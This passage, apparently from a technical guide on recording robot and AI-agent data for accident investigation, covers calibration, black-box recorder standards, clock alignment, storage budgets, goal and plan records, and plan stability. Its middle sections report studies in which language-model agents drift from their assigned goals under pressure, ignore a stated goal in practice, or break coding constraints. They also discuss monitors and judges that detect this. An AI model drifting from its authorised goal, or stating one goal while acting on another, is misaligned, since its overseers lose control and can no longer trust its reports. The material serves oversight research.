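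A wrist camera moves with the arm, so R and t change continually, and the record needs the joint angles from the instant of each image as well as the frame's name. It also needs the calibration, which is the camera's measured position and orientation relative to the part of the robot that carries it. If someone knocks the camera and tilts it by 2 degrees, the calculated position of an object a metre away shifts by about 35 mm, enough for a finger to strike the cup instead of passing beside it. To correct for that error, an investigator has to compare the calibration in use at the time with a fresh measurement.

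Even careful designs can omit the coordinate frame in which a pose is measured. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a recorder for robots that move beds and trolleys around a hospital. The paper's example of a stored pose has a timestamp, a position and an orientation, but no field for the frame. This works only as long as everyone on the team remembers which frame the poses use.

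Calibration data should include the measurements used to calculate the final values. For *The Rosario Dataset v2*, Soncini, Cremona and colleagues (2025) recorded three hours of data from the motion sensors of a field robot that drives along rows of soybeans, to estimate the sensors' noise. They fed the results into a program that calculated the cameras' position relative to those sensors. They published the calibration recordings with the dataset, so another team can repeat the calculation with better software.

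The opposite problem arises when a robot computes something from its calibration and discards the result. In *The Robot Data Factory*, Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues (2026) plan to store the depth images that a robot computes from pairs of camera images, even though software could recompute them later. An investigator wants the distances that the policy received, and a newer program or different calibration would give slightly different ones.

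Maps cause a similar problem over longer periods. The kitchen robot's memory placed the cup at certain map coordinates. If the robot has since rebuilt its map with a new origin, those coordinates may now refer to the middle of the floor, and the robot would search an empty spot. Without the map version in the record, this would look like a faulty memory when the actual cause was using coordinates from the old map.

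### The ethical black box

Most of these fields depend on the robot, which makes it hard for an outside investigator to read records from different manufacturers. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a common recorder in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They argued that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which continuously stores sensor data and internal status, because without one it would be hard to discover why a robot caused an accident and who was responsible. The RoboTIPS research project then set out to write the specification, as *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2020) describes. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published the first draft, version 0.1, for comment in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). The draft covers social robots, which are designed to interact with people.

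The draft defines three types of record:

- One meta data record identifies the robot, its manufacturer, the person responsible for it and the recorder itself.
- One "data data" record works as a table of contents. It gives the number of stored records, the times of the oldest and newest, and the place where the next one will go.
- Many robot data records hold what the robot measured, decided and did.

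The recorder writes robot data records in order until storage is full, then overwrites the oldest. It therefore holds the most recent period of operation. The length of that period is the number of records divided by the rate of writing, so 400 records written at one every two seconds cover the last 13 minutes and 20 seconds. A robot that keeps working after an accident will erase the evidence, so somebody has to stop the recorder or copy its contents in time. Mitrevski and colleagues describe hospital robots that would copy their records to a central server whenever they return to charge.

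Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot. Winfield and colleagues also hope that a robot could use the record to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule, because the robot would have to read its own recorder.

Three fields in the robot data record matter most for telling decisions apart from execution. `actD` holds the value demanded of an actuator, `actV` holds the actual value, and `decC` holds a code for the robot's decision with an optional reason in words. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected". On a robot with hand-written rules, the reason can identify the rule that fired, which is strong evidence. A reason written by the kitchen robot's language model would be a declared signal, open to the same doubts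 as a chain of thought. A policy that produces no text would leave the reason empty, as the draft allows.

The draft's main weakness is that it requires so little. Every record begins with its size and the recorder's date and time. Of the 18 further fields listed for robot data, only the robot's own time and a checksum (a short code that reveals whether the record has changed) are required, so a manufacturer could comply with a recorder that stores no movement data. The draft's own sample record includes the actual wheel angles but not the commanded ones, so a reader can't check whether the wheels turned as commanded. The sample also omits the robot's time, even though that field is required. The list has no dedicated field for joint force, pose, coordinate frame, calibration or policy version, though manufacturers can add their own.

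The suggested rates are also low. By default, the recorder stores movement once every two seconds and a camera image once every ten, and adds records for irregular events such as a user's command. The kitchen robot can drop a cup and close its gripper again between two records. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident with a powered exoskeleton that did slightly better. It recorded twelve values each second, time-stamped together, including elbow position and torque.

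### Later standards

In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield calls the draft incomplete and promises further versions. The project's *publications and useful links* page has entries up to 2025 but lists no later draft. Designers should treat version 0.1 as a useful vocabulary and set their own list of required fields.

A separate standard, 7001-2021 from the engineering association IEEE (2021), defines measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, so an assessor can determine how far a system complies. StandICT.eu's *IEEE* entry on the project behind it says one aim was to let accident investigators trace the internal process that led to an accident, and one suggested mechanism was secure storage comparable to a flight recorder. The concern came partly from driverless cars. Their simple event recorders showed investigators what went wrong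 but not why, according to IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. A designer could use 7001 to set the level of transparency and the black box draft as a starting point for choosing which fields to record.

The newest effort is an international standard for data used to train robots. Work on it began on 9 January 2026, according to *Humanoid robot datasets*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. In *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) draw on their work on the standard and say each dataset should specify its clocks, timestamping rules, calibration, units and the relationships between coordinate frames. They have an interest in promoting the standard, but an accident investigator needs the same information, and the black box draft lacks most of it.

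### Aligning the clocks

The sample log in the black box draft gives two conflicting commands the same time. A user's "Halt" command is logged at 08:40:27.100. A "Run" command appears eight records later, between entries for 08:40:38 and 08:40:40, but its time is also 08:40:27.100. This is almost certainly a copying error in the document. If a real log had this error, a reader who sorted it by time would think the user had told the robot to stop and go at the same instant.

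A robot's timestamps can be wrong for subtler reasons. Each second, the kitchen robot's motor controller might take 1,000 readings, its cameras might take 30 images and its policy might make 10 decisions, while the language model makes one call every few seconds. These parts often run on different computers whose clocks disagree. The table follows the end of the first grasp, with times in seconds after 14:02.

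| Event | True time | Clock error | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Object held" reaches the language model's computer | 8.000 | 200 ms fast | 8.200 |
| Grip force falls as the cup slips | 8.100 | none | 8.100 |
| Policy orders the gripper to open for another try | 8.200 | 150 ms slow | 8.050 |

The report that the robot was holding the cup was correct when it reached the language model's computer. The cup then slipped, and the policy sensibly opened the gripper. But because of clock errors of a fifth of a second or less, the recording shows the policy opening the gripper, the cup falling, and then the report arriving. An investigator would conclude from this order that the policy dropped the cup and misreported it.

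Two computers can measure the difference between their clocks by exchanging messages. The first sends a message at t₁ by its own clock. The second receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃ by its clock, and the reply arrives at t₄ by the first clock. The second clock's offset is

θ = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

If the times are 0, −145, −144 and 11 milliseconds, the offset is −150, so the second clock is 150 milliseconds behind the first. The formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. Clocks also drift, so the recorder should repeat the measurement during the run and store each result. An analyst can correct the times afterwards without altering the originals.

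Soncini and colleagues synchronized the clocks on their field robot more thoroughly. A satellite receiver supplies the time and a precise pulse every second. Software speeds up or slows down the robot's computer clock until it matches, which avoids sudden jumps, and the camera's driver then aligns the camera's clock with the computer's. The satellite receivers deliver 5 positions a second, the cameras 15 images and the motion sensors 200 readings, all on the same time base.

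The wheel sensors are the exception because the computer stamps their readings on arrival, so each recorded time includes a delay of unknown length. The recorder that Mitrevski and colleagues designed does something similar with any message that lacks a timestamp. Both approaches are reasonable, provided the record shows whether a time refers to the measurement or to its arrival. When the sensor supplies a time, it is better to store both the measurement time and the arrival time. The black box draft does a version of this by including the robot's time alongside the recorder's.

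Small timing errors can matter a great deal when software combines data from different sensors. Liu and colleagues cite a 40-millisecond offset between a camera and a motion sensor that led to position errors of up to 10 metres in a system that tracks its own movement. They also calculate that if a person and a robot approach each other at a combined 2 metres a second, a timing uncertainty of 100 milliseconds amounts to 20 cm, which could decide whether the robot stops in time.

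Timestamps alone aren't enough to determine which data a policy used for a decision, even if the clocks are perfect. A policy may take 80 milliseconds to process an image, and two more images may arrive before it issues a command. The movement in progress may also come from an action chunk that the policy predicted earlier. The safest remedy is to record the identifiers of the images and joint readings used for each prediction, and the identifier of the prediction behind each command. An analyst can then trace cause and effect through the identifiers and use the timestamps to measure durations.

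### How much data the sensors produce

An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has three bytes per pixel, or 921,600 bytes. Three cameras at 30 images a second produce

3 × 921,600 × 30 × 3,600 ≈ 299 GB an hour

Now take seven joints and store the commanded position, actual position and force of each as 8-byte numbers, 1,000 times a second:

7 × 3 × 8 × 1,000 × 3,600 ≈ 0.6 GB an hour

Joint data can distinguish a bad decision from bad execution. It takes up about one five-hundredth of the space of the images, so cutting it is a poor way to save storage.

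Compression changes each data type's share of the storage. Haddadin and colleagues estimated, for planning purposes, the storage needed for a larger robot that has a wheeled base, a seven-joint arm with a hand, seven high-definition image streams and a laser scanner. Their estimate assumes continuous operation.

| Data | Before compression | Stored |
|---|---|---|
| Seven image streams | 1,306 MB/s | 19.2 MB/s |
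| Laser scanner | 21.0 MB/s | 5.2 MB/s |
| Joints, touch, motion and reference positions | 14.0 MB/s | 14.0 MB/s |
| Total | 1,341 MB/s | 38.4 MB/s, or 3.3 TB a day |

The last group of sensors makes up about 1% of the raw data but 36% of what the robot stores. The arm alone accounts for 10.7 MB a second, about 64 times the estimate above for seven joints. This is mostly because, under the plan, each of the thousand readings a second includes quantities from a mathematical model of the arm, such as its inertia and the pull of gravity on it, as well as the arm's state. An investigator could recompute many of these quantities from the joint angles and speeds, given the exact version of the model. Storing that version once instead of these quantities would save much of the space, but the recomputed values might differ slightly from those the controller used.

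The planned video compression shrinks images by a factor of about 68. The same factor would reduce the kitchen robot's 299 GB an hour to 4.4 GB, though smaller images may not compress as well. Compression also discards detail, which rarely matters for seeing whether a cup is in a rack but can alter the distances in a depth image. Haddadin and colleagues advise either storing depth without loss or measuring the error that compression introduces.

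### Continuous, reduced-rate and event-triggered recording

A designer who can't keep everything can record less often, or keep full detail only around notable events. In event-triggered recording, the robot holds the last 30 seconds of data in temporary memory, which takes 2.5 GB for the three cameras. When a trigger fires, the robot saves those 30 seconds and the next 30. The table compares these options for uncompressed images, assuming three triggers an hour.

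| Method | Camera data per hour | A slip lasting 50 ms | The unexplained wiping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 299 GB | One or two images per camera | Complete |
| One image every 10 seconds | 1 GB | A 1 in 200 chance of an image | A few images at best |
| Event-triggered | 15 GB | Full detail if a trigger fires | Nothing, unless a trigger fires |

It is easy to think of good triggers for the slip, such as a sudden loss of grip force. It is harder to think of one for the wiping, because no part failed, no force was unusual, and the robot completed the errand. A trigger catches the kinds of event that its designer anticipated, but many investigations begin with behaviour that nobody anticipated. A designer could add a rule that fires when the gripper touches an object not mentioned in the current sub-task, but there will always be other behaviour that the rules don't cover.

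Combining the methods works better than choosing one. The kitchen robot could record joint data and commands continuously at full rate (0.6 GB an hour), compressed video continuously (about 4.4 GB an hour), and uncompressed images only around triggers (15 GB an hour). The total would be about 20 GB an hour instead of 300, and the joint data, commands and compressed video would still capture the wiping if no trigger fired.

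Another way to save space is to store a reading only when it changes. Mitrevski and colleagues' recorder allows this. Each source has a maximum rate and a filter that can ignore insignificant changes. The filter must compare each reading with the last one it stored. If it compares with the previous reading instead, a joint that moves half a degree between readings will never cross a one-degree threshold, however far it travels. A gap in the record could also mean a motionless joint, a dead sensor or a lost message. Storing one reading a second regardless of change lets an analyst tell a joint that stayed still from a sensor that stopped reporting.

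## Recording goals and detecting when they change

Joint angles and video can show that a kitchen robot put down a cup and wiped the counter, but not whether the wiping served its assigned task, interrupted it or replaced it. That depends on the robot's goal, which no sensor measures. A record can include the goal a person gave the robot and any goal its software declared along the way. An analyst still has to infer from the robot's behavior which goal it was actually pursuing.

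### The fields for one goal

Each goal needs its own entry in the record because one goal can span hundreds of tool calls and one message can set several goals. The table shows two entries for the kitchen robot, assuming the language model ordered the wiping.

| Field | The errand | The wiping |
|---|---|---|
| Goal as given, word for word | "Put the red cup in the dishwasher" | "Wipe up the spill" |
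| Who gave it | Resident, signed in by phone | Language model, third planning call |
| Parent goal | None | None stated |
| Authority | Resident's request | None on record |
| Start and end | 14:01:20 to 14:03:50 | 14:02:30 to 14:03:05 |
| Suspended | 14:02:30 to 14:03:05 | Never |
| Stated reason for the switch | Not applicable | "Counter is wet" |
| How it ended | Completed | Completed |

The parent step stored with each action shows what started the wiping, while the parent goal shows its purpose. That purpose may be unrelated to the errand, even if a planning call made during the errand started the task.

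A harness should add each new goal as a separate entry, because overwriting a single "current goal" field erases the record of when the goal changed. It should also record proposed changes separately from approvals. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, includes scenarios that separate the original objective, a request to change it and the confirmed authorisation. An agent fails if it treats someone else's reframing of the task as approval.

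*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives a formal reason to record who issued an instruction. If two runs leave identical records but only one involved drift, a monitor that uses only those records must classify both the same way, so it will be wrong about one. For example, if a voice told the robot to clean up first, the transcript would be the same whether the voice came from the resident or the television. Including an authenticated identity in the record would distinguish the two cases.

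### Authorised switches, subgoals, interruptions and drift

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines drift as a change in the agent's governing objective that no authenticated source has authorised. Refining a task doesn't count as drift. For example, an agent fixing a login bug hasn't drifted if it updates a related security library, but it has if it moves on to unrelated database queries. The table applies this distinction to the wiping.

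| Kind of change | What it would mean in the kitchen | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised switch | A resident told the robot to clean instead | A new instruction, its source, and an end time for the errand |
| Subgoal | The robot needed a dry counter to move the cup safely | The errand as parent goal, and images of the spill in the way |
| Interruption | A standing rule put spills first | The rule, and times when the errand stopped and resumed |
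| Drift | Nobody authorised the wiping and the errand didn't need it | None of the above, in a record complete enough to contain them |

Nobody mentioned the spill, which rules out a spoken order during the errand. The other three remain possible, and finding the cause of the wiping doesn't settle which is correct. If an old memory entry prompted it, whether the robot had authority to wipe depends on who wrote the entry and whether they meant it as a standing rule. If the policy started wiping on its own, the robot's behavior changed but the planner's goal did not.

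*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives another definition, under which an agent drifts when a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. An example is a checking agent that keeps rejecting answers that already satisfy the task. The agent is authorised to check answers, so the test of authority would not detect the problem, even though it would waste the whole run. Detecting both problems requires recording the effort spent on each subgoal as well as permissions.

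Drift can also build up through individually reasonable steps. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts these cases by what expands: the agent's access to data, its use of tools, the people or things it affects, or the time over which it acts. The robot might wipe one spill, then the whole counter, and then save a reminder to clean every day. The reminder remains after the errand ends, and a record of only the robot's movements would not include it.

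Analysts need a rule for when drift begins. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) places the start at the first operational step that violates the agent's role, goal or evidence, and excludes preparatory steps unless they change the authorised course. Under this rule, it is debatable whether drift in the kitchen began when the robot put down the cup or when it started to wipe. Storing both times lets another analyst apply a different rule. The paper also distinguishes replacing a goal from pursuing a side-task alongside it, which is another reason the record should allow two active goals at once.

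### Measuring drift in a simulated fund

Drift is easiest to measure in an artificial task where every action clearly belongs to one goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, set the goal as either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The stocks fell into two groups, one for each goal. At each three-month step, the agent received a budget and bought or sold stocks through tools.

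The experiment had four settings:

- **Baseline.** The agent had its goal, no holdings and nothing to pull it off course.
- **Adversarial pressure.** For 30 steps, news articles and emails argued for the competing goal without ordering the agent to adopt it.
- **Goal switching.** The agent first pursued the competing goal as a temporary measure, until the fund reached a target such as $5 billion under management. It then had to recognise that it had met the target and return to its main goal for 10 steps.
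- **Both together.** After the agent met the temporary target, messages pressed it to carry on with the temporary goal.

The score for drift through action compares investments in the evaluated run with those in the baseline run:

GD_actions = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if the result is negative

Here φ is the share of the available money that the agent invested in stocks that fit its main goal, and b and e stand for the baseline and evaluated runs. In the paper's example, the agent invested 80% of its money in these stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the evaluated run, so the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Money left unspent in the evaluated run raises the score because the agent was repeatedly reminded to invest.

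The score for drift through inaction applies only after a temporary goal:

GD_inaction = ψ_e − ψ_b, or 0 if the result is negative

Here ψ is the share of the final portfolio that remains in stocks suited to the temporary goal.

To see how the scores differ, suppose an agent ends its temporary phase with a portfolio of $100 million, of which $95 million is in high-emission stocks. Its main goal is now to reduce emissions. Each quarter for ten quarters, it invests another $10 million in low-emission stocks and sells nothing. Every purchase is correct, so its score for drift through action is 0. If prices stay the same, high-emission stocks make up $95 million of the final $200 million portfolio. With a baseline share of zero, its score for drift through inaction is 0.475.

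A log of that agent's tool calls would contain ten correct purchases and no mistakes. A stock that an agent never sells produces no event, so the evidence has to come from a snapshot of the portfolio. If the kitchen robot had set down the cup to wipe the spill and never gone back for it, every tool call might still have succeeded. The record should therefore include the state of whatever the goal concerns, both at regular intervals and whenever a goal starts, changes or ends. It should also list the goals that remain open.

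All four models date from 2024, so their individual results are now dated. Under pressure, with a system prompt that only stated the goal, scores for drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt reduced these scores significantly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs with a temporary goal, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of 16 steps. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action.

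### Continuing another model's run

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, alongside the older GPT-4o mini. Their score describes the portfolio at a single step *t*:

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in conflicting stocks) / total budget

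If three-quarters of the money is in suitable stocks and the rest in conflicting ones, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score returns to 0 when the agent corrects its portfolio, so it can show recovery as well as drift. It requires no baseline run but needs a snapshot at every step.

The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. Each model then continued for 10 steps from the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model generally made the drift worse. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. In another test, the inherited history included a temporary phase of 32 steps and 10 more steps by GPT-4o mini, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within 10 steps.

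Most models in that second test named the new goal correctly but only partly followed it, investing new money for profit while keeping the low-emission stocks they already held. Qwen3-235B did the same in a run without inherited history. It wrote that profit was its sole objective and named two holdings as prime candidates for sale, then kept both because it had "no explicit sell orders". A record of stated goals alone would show a successful switch in all these runs. Arike and colleagues had found that older models' stated goals closely tracked their drift scores, so the reliability of stated goals varies with the model and the situation.

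Some apparent drift came from the wording of the goal. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal perfectly until Menon and colleagues added a line to the system prompt clarifying that the budget included existing investments, after which it did so consistently. If a record shortened the goal to "maximise profit", readers could mistake the effect of a vague instruction for disobedience.

The researchers also reversed the goal by editing the system prompt after 15 steps, without a message announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude model consistently kept to the old goal. If a recorder had saved the prompt only at the start, those runs would look faithful, and the models that switched correctly would appear to have drifted. The record of each model call therefore needs a pointer to the version of the system prompt in force.

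When one model takes over from another, the record should identify which model produced each earlier step. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that a coding agent taking over inherits both the conversation and the files its predecessor changed. A snapshot at the handover helps an investigator separate a fault the second model inherited from one it caused.

Inherited drift was weaker in a second simulation, where agents decided the order in which to treat emergency room patients. They were instructed to put insured patients first but pressured to go by medical need. The drift score was the number of patient pairs in the wrong order divided by the number that could have been. Most models returned to the assigned ordering after taking over a drifted run. An agent with a high drift score here would be treating the sickest patients first, because drift scores measure distance from an instruction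 rather than harm.

### Drift in coding work

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) measured drift in software tasks closer to ordinary work. GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each handled 12 requests under a standing constraint, such as using cached login details for speed. The code contained comments with arguments against the constraint. When those arguments were about security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose over time and reached 100% by the ninth request. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke the same constraint, so the trend depends heavily on the model.

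The researchers detected violations by searching the code for fixed text patterns, such as a call that revalidates a login. They found this more reliable than asking a language model to judge intentional drift. The method works only because they designed each constraint as a yes-or-no choice that leaves a recognisable trace in the code. It also can't distinguish an agent that abandoned a rule from one that tried to follow it and failed. In one set of runs without pressure, violations detected by the pattern search increased, but the language model judge found no matching plans to violate the rule, so the agent may have lacked the skill to follow it. To check this, an investigator needs both the finished code and the agent's messages.

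### When actions don't sort neatly

The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and all the tests forced a choice between two options. Real work rarely presents such a clear choice. Opening a cupboard might serve the errand, the cleaning or neither, and there is no baseline recording of the same errand on the same day without the spill to compare it with. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers still lack a criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from drift, and that the proposed measures are early and not standardised.

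**Sorting steps by subgoal.** A list of expected subgoals can replace a baseline. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals. Human annotators recorded which subgoal each step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Language models then made the same judgements from the full run. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, the model chosen as the judge, with a human reviewer. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give rare and common answers equal weight.

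| Judgement about a step | Language model | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal it targets | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether it completes the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge can sort steps by purpose almost as well as a person, for about 80 cents per task. It is much worse at recognising progress, which an analyst needs in order to detect an agent stuck on a subgoal. The tasks also suited the method, because the researchers kept only those with clear goals and a fixed order of subgoals.

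This approach gives some evidence about newer models. In one run, Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions, but a check of the final result would not have flagged the run as inefficient. An agent that spends many steps this way may be confused rather than pursuing a different goal, so "irrelevant to any listed subgoal" is a safer label than "drift".

**Checking for false alarms.** A judge's detection rate can't be interpreted without its false alarm rate. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted faults in runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that received only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in four categories that left the reply unchanged. But its input was identical for the faulty and clean runs, and it flagged both at the same rate. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it caught all of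 these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

Even with that result, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 errands contained real drift, the other 990 would produce about 36 false alarms. *Recursive Governance* (2026) therefore proposes two thresholds, one that sends a run to a person for review and a higher one that takes the agent offline. So far, only a simulation supports this scheme.

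Judges can also disagree about the label itself. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) studies a narrower failure, in which an agent acts on an outdated fact even though the current one is in its prompt. Agreement between two passes of the same judge was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with a judge from another model family was only 0.37. Where people disagreed with the main judge, they found less drift. A drift label should therefore be stored with the judge's model, version and instructions.

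**Comparing with a reference plan.** *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) compares an agent's actions with a plan that ordinary software compiles and the agent never receives. This can distinguish abandoning a goal from acting on the wrong object, such as putting the wrong cup in the dishwasher. When Arjmandi removed the component that stored the agent's commitments, the abandonment score rose from 0 to 1. But that agent could hardly follow a plan it had never received, so the score may show little more than that its actions differed from the plan. The result comes from one game, with usable scores from two runs, and no agent in the project completed a level.

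**Inferring a goal from movement.** Goal recognition methods take a list of candidate goals and estimate how well the movements so far fit each one. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the most accurate method ranked the correct goal first in 14% of cases after a tenth of the path, 36% at the halfway point and 56% at the end. These rates are far too low to support an automatic alarm. Elhadad (2026) explains in *GRAIL* that many methods assume the agent acts optimally, so they can misread a clumsy robot. Elhadad's alternative learns from imperfect demonstrations and performs better on suboptimal behaviour. Methods can also misread an agent that has false beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this by comparing an agent's behaviour with its internal beliefs.

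Robot policies add another difficulty because the scene can override the instruction. *DeRail* (2026) describes a policy that was moving a bowl when it was told to turn on a stove. In one run it finished the bowl task anyway, and in another it moved partway back towards the bowl task. The record must include the time of the new instruction and the movements that followed, since either alone would give the wrong account.

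The researchers also gave the policy the same observation with four different instructions, and in some situations the predicted movements were nearly identical. An investigator could run this test on the kitchen robot using the images and joint readings from just before it began wiping. If the policy predicts wiping both when told to carry the cup and when told to clean the counter, the scene probably triggered the wiping. If it predicts wiping only when told to clean, the investigator should look for a cleaning instruction from the planner.

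## Recording plans and measuring their stability

A robot can pursue one goal through several plans. When the kitchen robot found the shelf empty, its errand stayed the same, but its next steps had to change. A plan is only a declared signal, but it is worth storing because it shows what the robot was about to do, which the goal and the list of completed actions don't show.

### What to store for each version

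Suppose the robot's first plan also included closing the dishwasher door, but the resident later finds the door open and the action log has no entry for closing it. From the log alone, an investigator can't tell whether the planner never included the step, a later revision dropped it, or it was still in the plan when the robot stopped. Telling these three faults apart requires reading every version of the plan.

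The table shows the versions for the errand, again assuming that the language model ordered the wiping.

| Version | Time | Event before the revision | Steps still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01:22 | Resident's request | Go to shelf, grasp, go to dishwasher, place, close door |
| 2 | 14:01:55 | Shelf empty, cup on the counter | Go to counter, grasp, go to dishwasher, place, close door |
| 3 | 14:02:30 | "Counter is wet" | Set down cup, take cloth, wipe, pick up cup, go to dishwasher, place, close door |

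The event field should point to an observation, such as a camera image or a failed tool call. For version 2 of the plan, this is the robot's camera image of the empty shelf. Version 3 has only a stated reason, the spill, until an analyst finds an image of it among the inputs to that planning call. The record therefore needs separate fields for stated reasons and observations.

Each version also needs a pointer to the version it replaced, the steps already finished, the dependencies between steps ("place" needs a successful "grasp"), any human approval, and the time and tokens used for planning. As with goals, the harness should add each version as a new entry instead of overwriting the last one.

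### Plan distance

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared two ways to replace a plan that no longer fits the situation: planning again from scratch and repairing the existing plan. They argued that it is valuable for a new plan to stay close to the old one. They called this property stability, by analogy with the term in control theory, as *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) explains. The usual measure is plan distance:

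D = actions dropped from the old plan + actions added in the new one

At the empty shelf, four of the kitchen robot's steps still apply: grasp, go to dishwasher, place, close door. A repair that adds "go to counter" and keeps the rest has a distance of 1. A fresh plan might add "go to counter" and "rinse" but drop "close door", which gives a distance of 3. A larger distance means a less stable plan, but not necessarily a worse one. Rinsing may be a good idea, but dropping "close door" leaves the door open.

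Fox and colleagues built a repair method on an existing planner called LPG and found that it produced stable plans more efficiently than replanning did, and that the plans were more stable. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, reports that in Fox and colleagues' tests on DriverLog-Time, a planning problem about drivers and deliveries, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, compared with 66.0% for replanning. Changes to the first step are especially disruptive for anyone who has already started to act on the plan.

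Tewari also cites a 2026 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, in which AI agents revised travel itineraries after disruptions. Repair methods kept 86–92% of the itinerary, while replanning kept 57–65%. The gap appears with language models as well as with older planning software. The two studies measured different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

Plan distance is easy to compute, but the result depends on choices that the record should state:

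- **Finished steps.** If the analyst compares the complete old plan with the new one, "go to shelf" counts as dropped and the repair's distance rises from 1 to 2.
- **Detail.** If each step includes a location, "grasp at shelf" becomes "grasp at counter". That adds one dropped action and one new one, so the same repair has a distance of 3.
- **Wording.** A language model may rename "place" as "put in rack" without changing its intention, which adds 2. Giving each step an identifier, and having the planner reuse it for steps it keeps, avoids this.
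- **Order.** Swapping "place" and "close door" gives a distance of 0, although the robot would then push the cup against a closed door.

One way to include order is to find the longest sequence of steps that both plans contain in the same order, then count the steps in each plan that are outside it. For the swapped plan, that sequence has three steps and leaves out one step from each plan, so the distance is 2. Dividing by the plans' combined length of eight steps gives 0.25, which makes distances comparable between long and short plans.

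### Judging revisions against events

A stable plan is desirable only while its assumptions hold. Stability matters because a person may have approved the plan, or another robot may be waiting for the dishwasher door to close, and every change forces them to check the plan again or adjust their own. But a robot that keeps reaching for a cup on an empty shelf also has a stable plan, even though its assumption that the cup is there is false.

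Suppose two robots each run ten errands, and someone has moved the cup in five of them. The first robot revises its plan only in those five errands, by a distance of 2 each time. The second makes revisions of the same size, but only in the five errands where the cup hasn't moved. Both have an average distance of 1 per errand, so the average doesn't show which robot responded to the moved cups.

| | Plan revised | Plan kept |
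|---|---|---|
| An event undermined the plan | Responsive | Stubborn, or right to ignore a minor problem |
| No such event | Restless, or improving a poor plan | Steady |

An analyst can compute two rates from this table: the share of undermining events that led to a revision, and the share of revisions that followed such an event. Both are 100% for the first robot and 0% for the second. Computing the first rate requires a record of undermining events that did not lead to a revision, and a system that logs only plan changes lacks these. The harness can record these events by testing each step's preconditions (the facts that must hold for the step to work) and storing every failed test, whether or not the planner responds. The time the robot then takes to recover is a separate measure.

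An event that comes just before a revision may not have caused it. An investigator can check by rerunning the planning call without the event, as with the memory entry about the shelf. A revision without an outside event may be sensible, since a planner can find a shorter route on a second attempt. Comparing the expected time or cost of the old and new plans helps distinguish an improvement from an aimless change.

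### When to repair, replan or give up

Even when an event clearly undermines a plan, the size of the right revision is debatable. Tewari treats it as a choice between repairing the plan, replanning from scratch and abandoning the goal, which includes handing the problem to a person. Each option has a net value:

Repair = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ·D_R(d)

Replan = V − c_P − σ·D_P

Abandon = W

V is the value of completing the best plan still available, and W is the value of giving up. The effort of computing a repair is c_R, and that of computing a fresh plan is c_P. Δ is the loss from using a repaired plan instead of the best fresh one. D_R and D_P are the plan distances for the repaired and fresh plans. The stability price, σ, is the burden that each changed step places on people or agents who rely on the plan. The effective depth of the damage, d, is the fraction of remaining steps that no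 longer work or that depend on one that doesn't.

The theory assumes that a repair's cost, quality loss and plan distance all start at zero and rise with depth. It also assumes that repair never changes more of the plan than replanning does, and that repairing a completely broken plan is no better than replanning if changes to the plan don't matter.

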